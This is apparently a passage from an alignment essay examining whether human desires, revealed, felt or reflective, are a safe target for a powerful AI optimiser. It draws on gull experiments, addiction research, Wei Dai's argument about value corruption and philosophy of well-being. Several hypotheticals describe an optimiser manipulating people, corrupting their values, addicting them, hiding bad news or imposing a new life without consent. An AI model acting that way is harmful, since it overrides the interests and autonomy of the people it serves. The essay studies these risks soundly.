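In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) repeated the rod test on a related species, using painted knitting needles. She hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so none of them had seen a parent. On average, they pecked the rod 21.7 times in 30 seconds and a card model of an adult's head 17.1 times. In a second experiment, they pecked the rod twice as often as the head (20.9 against 10.4). In a third, the difference was not significant (22.0 against 20.1). Ross-Smith suggests that most of the other models in the third experiment shared so many of the rod's features that they excited the chicks generally, which made them peck the plain head more too.

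In Tinbergen's original data from his earlier work on the red spot, chicks pecked more at a model with a black spot than at one with a red spot. He later blamed this on having shown the red-spotted model more often than the others, and adjusted his figures without redoing the experiment. In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues redid it. They found that chicks pecked most at the red-spotted model when all the models were shown equally often, but not when it was shown more often, as Tinbergen had done. So Tinbergen was broadly right, though his published numbers were partly a guess.

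The effect is real but moderate in size, and it doesn't appear everywhere. Cuckoo chicks are a standard example, because their begging is supposed to stimulate foster parents more than the begging of the parents' own young does. But *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) reports that when researchers played cuckoo begging calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts, the parents didn't bring more food, and the males brought less.

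It is also unclear why the rod triggers pecking. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest sees the bill from below, where the red spot looks long and thin. Ross-Smith found that a model of the bill seen from below drew no more pecks than the ordinary head. She found more support for the idea that chicks treat the rod as something like a worm, but couldn't rule out that the response is an accident of their nervous systems. Whichever explanation is right, a machine built to maximise pecking would fill the nest with rods, and the chicks would starve.

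However, a chick's peck is very different from a considered preference. Ross-Smith also found that chicks quickly adjust what they peck at as they gain experience, and people can do much more than that, including recognising that the needle is only a needle.

### A market that sells temptation

Yudkowsky's *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007) applies the idea to people. It begins with reports that at least three people had died after playing online games for days without rest. Yudkowsky says a chocolate bar has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything hunter-gatherers could find, so it matches their taste buds better than real food ever did. A game may likewise match our interest in challenge, rising scores and company better than real activities do.

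Competition can make games more addictive without anyone planning it. Yudkowsky suggests that a company that makes its game 5% more addictive may take half of a competitor's customers, and the competitor then has to respond. He expects this to continue past the point where most players are having fun and an unlucky few are ruined, even though players who lose their jobs can't pay the subscription. The market here is an optimiser that targets sales and searches over every product anyone can make. It also captures revealed preferences accurately, since people do choose the more tempting game.

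People can refuse what tempts them, but Yudkowsky argues that this ability also evolved and is limited for that reason. Ancestors with too little self-control ate whatever they saw, while those with too much may have starved themselves to please the gods. He adds that resisting temptation uses up a limited supply of mental energy. This theory was popular in 2007, but when 23 laboratories tested it together in 2016, they found an effect close to zero. His argument doesn't depend on the theory, because resisting can be unpleasant, and people can fail at it, without any supply running out.

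Readers of the essay made the better objection that people can avoid things they know will tempt them. Someone who finds sweets too tempting can look for a workplace without a vending machine, and one reader had never bought *World of Warcraft* because he expected to become addicted to it. Another said that in economic models such precautions are generally good enough, unless people underestimate their own weakness. That exception may be common, since treatment for addiction often begins with the patient admitting that she underestimated the problem. Supermarkets also put sweets beside the checkout, where they are hard to avoid.

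Still, temptation alone proves little about whether evolved desires are unsafe. The man who avoids the game would play it if it were on his computer, but his stated preference is not to, and a machine could serve that preference by keeping the game out of his way. Three deaths among millions of players are also weak evidence about the typical player, and Yudkowsky called such cases exceptional. He makes a good case against revealed preference as a target, but when people regret giving in to a temptation, their judgement about it is still sound.

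### Wanting without liking

Perhaps a machine could avoid the problem by aiming at enjoyment. This may be difficult, because experiments by the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge suggest that people don't always want things in proportion to how much they enjoy them.

In the 1980s, most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Berridge measured pleasure in rats by their facial expressions, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. If dopamine produced pleasure, blocking it should have stopped the lip-licking, but it made no difference, according to Robinson and Berridge's *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). They then destroyed 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. The rats never again ate or drank voluntarily, but they still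 licked their lips when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but they showed no more sign of liking it.

Robinson and Berridge concluded that the brain has partly separate systems for "wanting" a reward and for liking it, and in 1993 they based a theory of addiction on this difference. Repeated use of a drug makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive to the drug and to anything associated with it. This change can last for years after they stop. Because dopamine drives wanting, they want the drug more and more, even if their enjoyment of it stays the same or falls.

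In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press either of two buttons. One gave an infusion of salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small for them to feel. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. A machine would have concluded that they wanted the cocaine if it inferred their desires from their choices, but that they had no preference if it asked them.

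The separation between wanting and liking has held up well, although this assessment comes from Robinson and Berridge, who proposed the theory. They cite human studies in which suppressing dopamine reduced people's wanting but not their liking. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, gave milkshakes normal ratings for pleasantness even when they had become generally apathetic about rewards. Other evidence is more mixed. *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* (2024) reports that people with compulsive sexual behaviour felt more wanting than others when shown sexual material, but no more liking, which fits the theory. The researchers had also predicted that the gap in wanting would grow as the material became more explicit, but it didn't.

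The chemistry also seems more complicated than dopamine producing wanting and something else producing liking. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* (2021), 116 healthy volunteers rated how much they wanted and liked everyday objects such as batteries and candles. A drug that blocks opioid receptors lowered how much they wanted the objects. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) thinks that a single reward goal, often specified by genes, explains both why an animal works for something and what it feels on getting it. Evolution could then use one set of genes for both jobs instead of two.

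Even if Robinson and Berridge are right, the gap between wanting and liking is widest in addiction, and most people who try a drug don't become addicted. For heroin, they estimate that 25–40% do. Ordinary wants probably track enjoyment much better than addictive ones. But a machine that searched for whatever people pursue hardest would have no reason to limit itself to ordinary wants. Aiming at liking instead would avoid this problem, but liking also evolved, and a rat licks its lips at a sweet taste whether or not the food is good for it.

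### Wrong forecasts

Another possibility is to ask people what they want after they have thought about it, but they have to predict how they will feel. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson coined the word "miswanting" for desires based on a wrong prediction, so that a person gets what she wanted and likes it less than she expected, or not at all.

In 1998, Gilbert, Wilson and their colleagues asked assistant professors to predict how happy they would be in the years after a decision on tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected a refusal to make them much less happy for several years. But others who had been refused tenure within the previous five years said they were about as happy as those who had got it. Gilbert and Wilson thought people overlook how well they console themselves after a disappointment.

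People may prefer the arrangement that will please them less. Gilbert and Jane Ebert had photography students print two of their pictures and give one away. Some students could swap the pictures over the next few days, and the rest had to decide for good. Those who could swap liked their picture less. Other students predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference, and most of those who could choose between the two arrangements preferred the one that allowed swapping.

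The evidence for miswanting has held up less well than the evidence that wanting and liking are separate. In 2012, Linda Levine and her colleagues argued that much of people's apparent exaggeration of their future feelings came from how researchers worded their questions. Someone asked beforehand how an election will make her feel tends to answer about the election. If researchers later ask how happy she is in general, she answers about her whole life, and it looks as if she overestimated the election's effect. Forecasts were much more accurate when the questions matched. Gilbert and Wilson disputed this argument, but both sides accept that people make some errors and disagree about how large and common they are.

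The tenure result is fairly reassuring about the safety of our desires. It suggests that people who don't get what they want recover, and that people who do get it are often only less happy than they hoped. A machine could also correct these errors in forecasting by looking at how similar people felt afterwards. It would be overruling the person's own forecast, but for the sake of something she cares about.

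### When the judge is unreliable

In the examples so far, someone could later judge the desire to be a mistake, as when the player regrets the game or the professor finds that he is fine. In 2018, Wei Dai argued that this later judgement may also fail.

Wei Dai started from two known weaknesses of machine-learning systems. A system trained on one kind of example often does badly on another, a problem researchers call distributional shift. It can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool it. An image classifier that is right about ordinary photographs may confidently label a panda as a gibbon after the image is altered too slightly for people to notice. Humans also learned their values from a limited range of examples, with brains that nobody designed with foresight, and Wei Dai saw no reason to think that our values would be free of the same weaknesses.

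He once thought these weaknesses were like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. He came to think that sensible behaviour is the rarer case, found in a small region of possible situations whose borders are hard to define, and that people behave badly in much of the surrounding region.

If so, an AI that sincerely tried to give people what they want could unintentionally corrupt their values. It might give them so much power, or change their circumstances so quickly, that their moral ideas no longer applied. It might offer them something like a video game but far harder to resist. It might answer a user's request for moral arguments with one that was extremely persuasive but wrong. It would in effect be searching for adversarial examples when it tried to discover what people want most, because the options that score highest by a person's values include those that score highly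 only by mistake.

Wei Dai also worried about AI systems that deliberately manipulate people on behalf of someone else. He thought attackers would have an advantage because they can easily test whether manipulation has worked, by checking whether the target now holds the intended view. Defenders have to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Blocking all outside messages would prevent manipulation but also stop the person from learning anything, which might be acceptable to someone certain of their values but not to someone who expects to improve them.

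His fellow researchers mostly agreed that people sometimes judge badly, but several doubted that this showed as much as he thought. One pointed out that people have explicit reasoning as well as gut reactions, and that this reasoning works far beyond the conditions in which it evolved. People can understand orbital mechanics, for example, though their ancestors never needed to. A person who reasons carefully can also notice that a situation is strange and that her intuitions may not apply. The researcher added that human reasoning seems much more robust than machine learning, since adversarial examples fool machines even when they are very close to the inputs the machines learned from.

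Wei Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that we feel confused when they disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards what she already wants to believe, or we can be so confident in one that we ignore the other. He suggested that Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories show what happens when people exploit such failures, and he expected a powerful optimiser to exploit them better. The success of reasoning in science is also less reassuring here, because an engineer will find out if an orbital calculation is wrong, but a society that reasons its way to a bad moral conclusion may never find out.

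Another researcher asked what the comparison with machine learning added. Everyone already knew, the researcher argued, that in some situations people behave badly by the standards they would endorse on reflection, and the remedies for a fallible person look quite different from those for a fallible image classifier. Wei Dai replied that the comparison had made him much more distrustful of human judgement. That fairly describes his own change of mind, but it gives someone with a different starting point little reason to follow him, because an analogy can't show how limited the situations are where human judgement is reliable.

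The hardest question was how a person's values could be misaligned with themselves. An image classifier is wrong when its label doesn't match what is in the picture, but when a person's values rank two strange outcomes, there seems to be nothing for the ranking to match. If the outcomes were entirely alien to her, she might be indifferent between them.

Wei Dai said he had no complete answer. He thought that an essentially random ranking shouldn't count as what someone really values, just as we wouldn't defer to a value caused by a cosmic ray striking their brain. He also suggested that we value things as we picture them, so our values will fail in situations we can't picture correctly, even if nothing is wrong with the values themselves. Some ineffective charities may succeed this way, by fooling the part of the mind that estimates how much good we are doing. This second suggestion is easier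 to defend, but it makes the failure a factual mistake, which a better-informed machine might correct.

A later commenter argued that either people can never identify the situations in which their values misfire, and the problem has no solution, or they can, and a machine with an accurate model of a person could avoid those situations. But people can often recognise a bad influence beforehand, or afterwards with help, and still not recognise it while they are under it. Suppose a woman asks her AI for the best case against a moral view she has always held. She doesn't want to be talked into something false, and a good copy of her values will include that. But the machine also needs a way to tell which persuasive arguments are false, and no copy of her values contains that information. It would have to be either good at moral reasoning or so cautious that it was hardly any use to her. The same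 difficulty arises if its target is what she would conclude after reflection, because someone has to decide which arguments she meets while reflecting.

### Whether selection tracked what is good

Wei Dai hoped that we could use philosophical reasoning to work out which of our values deserve trust. But that reasoning relies on moral judgements that also have an evolutionary history, and some philosophers think this history undermines those judgements.

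Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain evolutionary debunking arguments with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but the pill gave you no reason to hold it. According to these arguments, natural selection is like the pill because it shaped our values without tracking what is really good. For example, parents who favoured their own children left more descendants, so parents would have come to think this favouritism right whether or not it is. If selection did shape our values this way, they are unjustified until we find other support for them.

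Global debunking arguments apply to all our moral values. Joyce thinks that we evolved a capacity for moral judgement because it helped us cooperate, so we can explain our moral beliefs without supposing that any of them are true. Sharon Street argues that if moral truths were independent of what anyone thinks, selection would be extremely unlikely to have led us to them. Dale and Saad consider an ambitious version, which concludes that our values are deeply mistaken and that we have no way of correcting them. There would then be no safe target. We couldn't even tell a machine to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, because our judgement that it ought to do so would also be in doubt.

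They don't endorse this conclusion, and they call the status of debunking arguments extremely controversial. If an argument would overturn most of what someone believes, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up the beliefs. Street herself responds by denying that moral truths are independent of us. Nobody tries to debunk the rules of etiquette by pointing out that they could have been different, because we take those rules to depend on our attitudes. If morality also depends on our attitudes, evolution can't have led us away from it wholesale.

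Dale and Saad point out that this gives only partial protection. Suppose moral truth is whatever people would settle on after careful reflection with full information, and a man thinks wasting food is always wrong. If people would drop this belief on reflection once they understood how it evolved, he is mistaken, even though morality depends on human attitudes.

Local debunking arguments target particular values. Philosophers have made them against retribution, selfishness and giving more weight to our own species. They are more plausible than arguments against all our values because they leave us some values with which to correct the suspect ones. They could also change a machine's target considerably. A system that combined everyone's preferences might have to leave out those that rest on hostility to outsiders, and a system that followed reflective preferences would have to consider debunking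 arguments if people would do so on reflection. But it is hard to decide where to stop. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns to discount our preference for our own species because it grew out of tribal loyalty, and then discounts the importance of friends and family on the same grounds.

Debunking arguments are easily confused with the mismatch argument, because both start from evolution and conclude that we should distrust our desires. The mismatch argument is that conditions have changed. A taste for sugar did people no harm when sugar was scarce, and they can call it harmful now by their own standards, since they would rather be healthy. This argument doesn't depend on any moral truth beyond their own judgement. A debunking argument would have been just as strong in the Stone Age, before conditions changed. Hostility towards the neighbouring tribe may have suited those conditions perfectly,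 and everyone in the tribe may have approved of it on reflection. Saying that they were all wrong requires a standard independent of their approval. Kazeev and Phan's case for an outside standard draws on both arguments.

The two arguments also call for different remedies. If the problem is mismatch, people can still use their considered judgement to correct their appetites, at least in situations they understand. But if selection never tracked the good, that judgement is also in doubt, and a machine might decide to revise it for us. Dale and Saad would rather have machines change their values too little in response to such arguments than too much. A machine that ignores a sound debunking argument will keep some of our errors, which people may be able to correct later, whereas one that accepts an unsound argument could abandon values that were keeping it safe.

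## The view that getting what we want is good for us on the whole

Someone can accept that evolution left people with some unfortunate appetites and still think that a person's desires are the best guide to what is good for her. A woman who loves chess, hates the sea and wants to live near her sister will probably do well living near her sister in an inland town with a chess club. A planner who ignored these desires would need a lot of luck to find her a better life. On this view, people sometimes regret getting what they wanted, but they would have more regrets if others chose for them. An optimiser that satisfied human desires would therefore leave most people better off.

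### Well-being as getting what one wants

The desire-satisfaction theory of well-being is the strongest form of this view. In its simplest version, it is good in itself for a person to get what she wants and bad in itself for her not to, and stronger desires count for more. Getting what she wants is good for her even if she doesn't know that she got it.

In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood describes how the theory spread among economists. In 1920, Arthur Pigou still thought welfare consisted of states of mind, and proposed money as an indirect measure of them. Later economists dropped the states of mind and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself.

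The main reason to believe the theory is that it is hard to see how we could benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her. The theory also explains why friendship and knowledge seem good for everybody, since nearly everybody wants them. If a man truly has no interest in friends, it isn't obvious that having some would do him any good.

One objection is that people want things that harm them. A man who has developed a severe allergy to cherries without knowing it may long for a slice of cherry pie. Many philosophers respond by counting only the desires he would have if he were fully informed. Heathwood instead counts all the desires the man actually has. Eating the pie is good in itself for him, but it will frustrate his later desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike, so on balance it is bad for him. If this is right, a machine that added up the man's desires over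 his whole life would keep him away from the pie without any standard beyond what he wants.

There is also a practical argument, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), for letting people judge their own interests. An ordinary person knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else, and she cares more about the result. A powerful optimiser might come to know more about her than she does, which would weaken the part of Mill's argument about knowledge. But a desire theorist can welcome the optimiser's knowledge, as long as it is used to get her what she wants.

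### The rational addict

Addiction seems to be the clearest case of people harming themselves by getting what they want. But *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) argues that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that addicts look ahead and follow a consistent plan.

In their model, a smoker's satisfaction at any moment depends on how much she smokes now (c), on what else she consumes, and on a stock of past smoking (S), which they call "consumption capital". In a simple version, the stock changes at the rate

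dS/dt = c − δS,

where δ is how quickly the effects of past smoking wear off. A larger stock lowers her satisfaction overall but makes an extra cigarette worth more to her. She knows this, so for her the full price of a cigarette is what she pays in the shop plus the cost of the harm it will do later. She is addicted if smoking more now leads her to smoke more in future. This happens when a larger stock raises the value of the next cigarette by more than it raises the full price.

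A strong addiction has a tipping point, S*. Near it, the equations reduce to dS/dt = λ(S − S*), where λ is positive, so any distance from the tipping point grows. Suppose δ is 0.2 a year, λ is 0.1 a year, and someone exactly at the tipping point smokes 20 cigarettes a day. A woman whose stock is 5% above it smokes 21.5 a day at first and about 31 a day twenty years later, while one whose stock is 5% below it starts at 18.5 and falls to about 9 over the same period. In the model, both women foresaw this and neither made a mistake. A period of stress can push someone past the tipping point, and she may go on smoking heavily after the stress has ended.

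Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier if somebody stopped them. They compared smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. They argued that such people will make the change once they find a way to raise its long-term benefits far enough above its short-term drawbacks. On this reading, the two-thirds of American smokers who want to quit still smoke because the short-term drawbacks of quitting are too large. According to *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, the model implies that governments should regulate addictive goods only because of the harm users do to others.

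Becker and Murphy's model shows that many familiar features of addiction, including sudden quitting, are compatible with a consistent plan, but not that addicts have such a plan. They also say that their concept of rationality is weak, because it allows people to discount the future as heavily as they like. A smoker who gave no weight to her future would count as rational, and a machine that carried out her plan perfectly might leave her with decades of illness. Her plan can therefore be rational in this sense even if she would not be glad of the result.

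### Whether a rational self lies behind our mistakes

Becker and Murphy defend people's desires by arguing that people make fewer mistakes in their choices than we think. The economist Robert Sugden defends people's choices by questioning whether there is a correct preference that they could get wrong.

Behavioural economists often treat inconsistent choices as errors. They try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control, and then help her get it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained in psychological terms how the inner agent reasons, or shown that its preferences would be consistent.

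In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and asked what they would sell it for valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups had the same options, since everyone could leave with either the mug or the money. It seems irrational for the valuation to double, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

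Better reasoning might not settle such cases. Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may still not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. So removing all of Joe's errors might leave his preference just as dependent on the display.

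Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purifying preferences doesn't require an inner agent if we define rationality by how well a person's attitudes fit together instead of how she reasons. This may answer the psychological objection, but there is often more than one way to make attitudes fit together. Joe could become consistent by always choosing cake or by always choosing fruit.

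Sugden's argument makes it harder to justify overruling people in the name of their true selves. It also makes it harder to use people's desires as a target for a machine. If Joe has no preference between cake and fruit until someone arranges the counter, a machine that arranges the counter will satisfy him however it arranges the food. Sugden proposes valuing people's opportunities to choose, without trying to identify preferences behind their choices. A machine with that target would give Joe more options, but it would still have to decide what to put at the front, which could affect what he chose.

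### Why an optimiser might foresee our objections

The best logical argument for the safety of our desires is that anyone who would reject an outcome, as Midas rejected his gold, must have some desire against it. A competent machine that optimised all of that person's desires would therefore predict the objection and do something else. This argument doesn't depend on whether addicts are rational.

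This argument covers more cases if the machine also counts desires about desires. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. He thought the important ones were second-order volitions, which are desires about which first-order desire to act on. His unwilling addict craves a drug and takes it, but wants not to act on the craving. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, also craves the drug and takes it, but has no preference about whether he acts on the craving.

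Many regrets about temptation fit this pattern. A man who loses a year to an online game may have wanted to play every time he sat down, but he objects that this desire controlled his life. If he had that objection all along, a machine's complete list of his desires would have included it.

Frankfurt's critics asked why second-order desires should have any special authority. Gary Watson complained in 1975 that it was arbitrary to stop at the second order, since a person could have desires about those desires too. Frankfurt had said that a person can end this series by committing himself decisively to one of his first-order desires. Frankfurt later admitted that this idea was "terribly obscure", as Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*.

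The argument about the optimiser requires only that the machine count second-order desires along with the rest, not that they have special authority. But without special authority, other desires can outweigh them. The machine might also end the conflict by changing a second-order desire rather than satisfying it. Frankfurt describes a willing addict, who is delighted to be addicted, and it may be easier to make an unwilling addict willing than to cure him.

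### The addict who never runs out

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, shows how a person's objection can be outweighed. He imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will give you all the supplies you need. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though the desire would become very painful if you waited more than an hour. Your life will otherwise go on as before.

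Imagine that someone offers to inject you with a drug that will make you crave another dose every morning, and promises to supply each dose. Most people would refuse, and would regret it if he injected them anyway. But if satisfying each morning's craving counts for +10 and a day of wishing you weren't addicted counts for −3, each day of addiction adds 7 to your total. A machine that maximised the sum of your satisfied desires would therefore addict you, even though it had predicted your objection and counted it in full.

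One could tell the machine to ignore desires you would rather not have. Parfit rejects this rule because someone in great pain strongly desires that it stop, and would rather not have that desire either. The rule would ignore her desire, so her pain couldn't be bad for her. He prefers to count only "global" preferences, which concern one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You have a global preference against being an addict, and you already took the morning cravings into account in forming it.

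Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that global preferences deserve this role. You can consider a single injection as a whole, so it isn't clear why your desire for it doesn't count as global too. A general preference can also be less sensible than the particular desires it opposes. For example, someone with a severe religious upbringing may disapprove of harmless pleasures that she enjoys every day. Heathwood thinks that if she can't get rid of the disapproval, she should put up with it and go on enjoying the pleasures.

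He also questions whether the case is possible. If you badly want the injection, notice that you are getting it and still want it while it happens, it is hard to believe that you feel no pleasure. But if you do feel pleasure and never run out of the drug, taking it is like having a morning coffee and no longer seems bad for you.

The craving may be more like an urge to act than like wanting coffee. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. One of his examples is Warren Quinn's man who turns on every radio he sees, though he has no interest in hearing anything. Heathwood thinks that only genuine attraction matters to well-being, so satisfying the urge does the man no good. He notes that his distinction is close to Robinson and Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking.

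A desire theorist can therefore answer Parfit by counting only what genuinely appeals to a person, or perhaps only her global preferences. Adding up the strength of everything she is driven to do won't work, which rules out the target that would be easiest to build from records of behaviour. Even the better versions of the theory let a powerful optimiser create new desires, as long as people find the objects of those desires attractive and can easily get them.

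### The experience machine

The optimiser might also only appear to satisfy our desires. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You wouldn't know you were in the tank. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel.

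Desire theories can accept this conclusion. Someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants by having the experience of writing one. Similarly, Parfit argues that if he strongly wants other people not to deceive him, it is worse for him if they do, even if he never finds out. An optimiser of desires would therefore have to make sure that people who want to write novels actually write them, or help them to do so.

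But some desire theorists think that a satisfied desire benefits you only if you know about it. They cite another of Parfit's cases, in which he meets a stranger with a serious disease and strongly wants him to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of it, and the recovery doesn't seem to improve Parfit's life. But on this view, an affair that a woman never discovers does her no harm. A machine with this target would still gain nothing by faking good news, but it would have a reason to hide bad news.

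Later studies suggest that Nozick's question measured several things at once. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard told students that they were already in an experience machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. When he said only that their real lives were quite different, 46% chose to stay. When he said that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. When he said that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, they split evenly. In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that about half of their participants would take a pill with effects similar to the machine's, while under a third would enter the machine.

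Some of the reluctance to plug in therefore seems to come from attachment to one's present life and dislike of tanks and electrodes. But about half of De Brigard's students were willing to give up everything they knew for a real life they had been told almost nothing about, so contact with reality probably matters to many people for its own sake. The desire theory passes Nozick's test if it requires the world to be as a person wants it, rather than only requiring her to believe that it is. De Brigard's results are a bigger problem for the theory, because the same person might refuse to enter the machine and, once connected, refuse to leave. An optimiser that asked for her approval only after connecting her would probably get it.

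### Desires that shrink to fit

In both cases, people have an objection that the machine could discover, but people who have long lived with deprivation may have none. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it changes in this way, without the person intending it, to fit what she can get. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

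Amartya Sen thought such changes make satisfaction a poor measure of how people are doing. He cites a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, even though widows were badly deprived. Martha Nussbaum describes women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They seem to have felt no anger about this until they learned about their situation through a government programme and began to demand better.

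An optimiser's ability to foresee objections would not protect such women. A machine that satisfied the desires they had at first would have left them without clean water. It might also learn from their case that lowering people's expectations is easier than digging wells.

H. E. Baber defends desire theories by replying that many people in these cases still want something better. They have chosen the best of a bad set of options, and would take a better one if offered it. This fits Nussbaum's example fairly well, since the women demanded clean water once they thought they could have it, and presumably wanted their children to be healthy all along. But Baber's reply doesn't apply to people whose desires really have shrunk.

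To assess her case, the theory needs a way to compare lives in which she would want different things, and Parfit offers one. He imagines choosing between staying at home to read *King Lear* and going to a party. He would be glad of either choice, but only mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have read the play, so reading it gives him the better evening. Parfit concludes that we should judge each alternative by the desires a person would have if she got it. By that test, a woman with few, mild and satisfied desires might be much worse off than she would be in a richer life where she wanted a great deal and got most of it.

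On this version, deprivation can be bad for people even if nobody complains about it, but the version also has an uncomfortable consequence, which Heathwood illustrates with a case he calls the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers to move you to a city you don't like, with a career and friends that don't interest you, and you can never see your family again. He will also give you a pill that gradually makes you want all this and stop missing your old life. You will end up with far more of your desires satisfied than if you had stayed. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for him, but he says he would refuse it and doesn't think refusing would be irrational. A powerful optimiser that used his account of well-being might impose the new life on him without letting him refuse.

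### What the argument assumes

The logical argument that our desires are a safe target assumes that the desire against an outcome exists before the machine acts. Heathwood discusses an example of Fred Feldman's in which Lois overhears someone at a museum say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and only then forms a desire not to be eaten by one. This doesn't matter in her case, because her general desire to stay alive already covers dinosaurs. But a powerful optimiser would consider many outcomes that nobody has imagined. People's general desires may not cover all of them, and some objections will form only when people live with the result.

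The machine could try to predict those later objections and count them in advance. But if its target includes desires people don't have yet, it also includes desires the machine could give them. The machine could then avoid a future objection by preventing anyone from forming it, as the billionaire's pill does. If its target includes only present desires, it will miss objections that haven't formed.

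The argument also assumes that the desire against the outcome outweighs the desires for it. Whether it does depends on how the machine measures the strength of a desire. In another of Heathwood's examples, you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you let your friend have it. You go on craving it all evening, but you never wish you had chosen differently. A machine that measured the force of your craving would have given you the slice, while one that measured your preference about the whole situation would not. The idea of satisfying all your desires doesn't determine which measure is right. When the desires belong to different people, one person's objection can also be outweighed by the combined wishes of everyone else, however strongly she feels it.

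Finally, the optimiser has to identify people's desires. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't do this from behaviour alone, so it would have to ask people what they want or make assumptions about it. To ask a woman about a possible future, it has to describe that future either as something she would gain or as the loss of the life she has. If her answer depends on the description, as the students' valuations of the mug depended on whether they already had it, the optimiser's wording could determine whether she objects.

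## The view that the target should be what we would want on reflection

If a woman's judgement of a possible future depends on how an optimiser describes it to her, the optimiser could aim instead for what she would want on reflection, and treat what she buys and says only as evidence of that. Philosophers had developed versions of this target for individuals long before Yudkowsky proposed one for humanity as a whole.

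### Lonnie and the milk

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person pictures the relevant facts vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments. A man who fears all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose his fear this way. The process uses only facts and logic, and nobody tells him what he ought to want. If his desire to collect stamps survives the process, it is rational even if other people think it pointless.

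Peter Railton offered a different version in "Moral Realism" (1986). Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him feel worse, while clear liquids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his own body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Railton holds that what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, which in this case is clear liquids.

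Lonnie-Plus advises Lonnie on Lonnie's situation rather than his own. He knows the town perfectly and doesn't need a map, but he would want Lonnie to have one. Theories that adopt what the informed person wants for himself get such cases wrong.

Lonnie's case is easy because he already wanted to feel better and lacked only a fact about milk. A machine with a good copy of his existing desires would bring him the same drink as one that served his reflective desires. The reflective view differs from the view that the only problem is a bad copy of our desires when information changes what a person ultimately cares about. Someone who visits a slaughterhouse may begin to care about animals she had never thought about, and a machine that served her old desires, however skilfully, would not act on this new concern.

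### The diamond in the other box

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with an easy case. Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for that box. The diamond is in box B. Giving him box A doesn't help him, because he wanted it only for the diamond he thought it contained. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B.

For harder questions, a machine would have to model Fred's mind and predict what he would want under four conditions:

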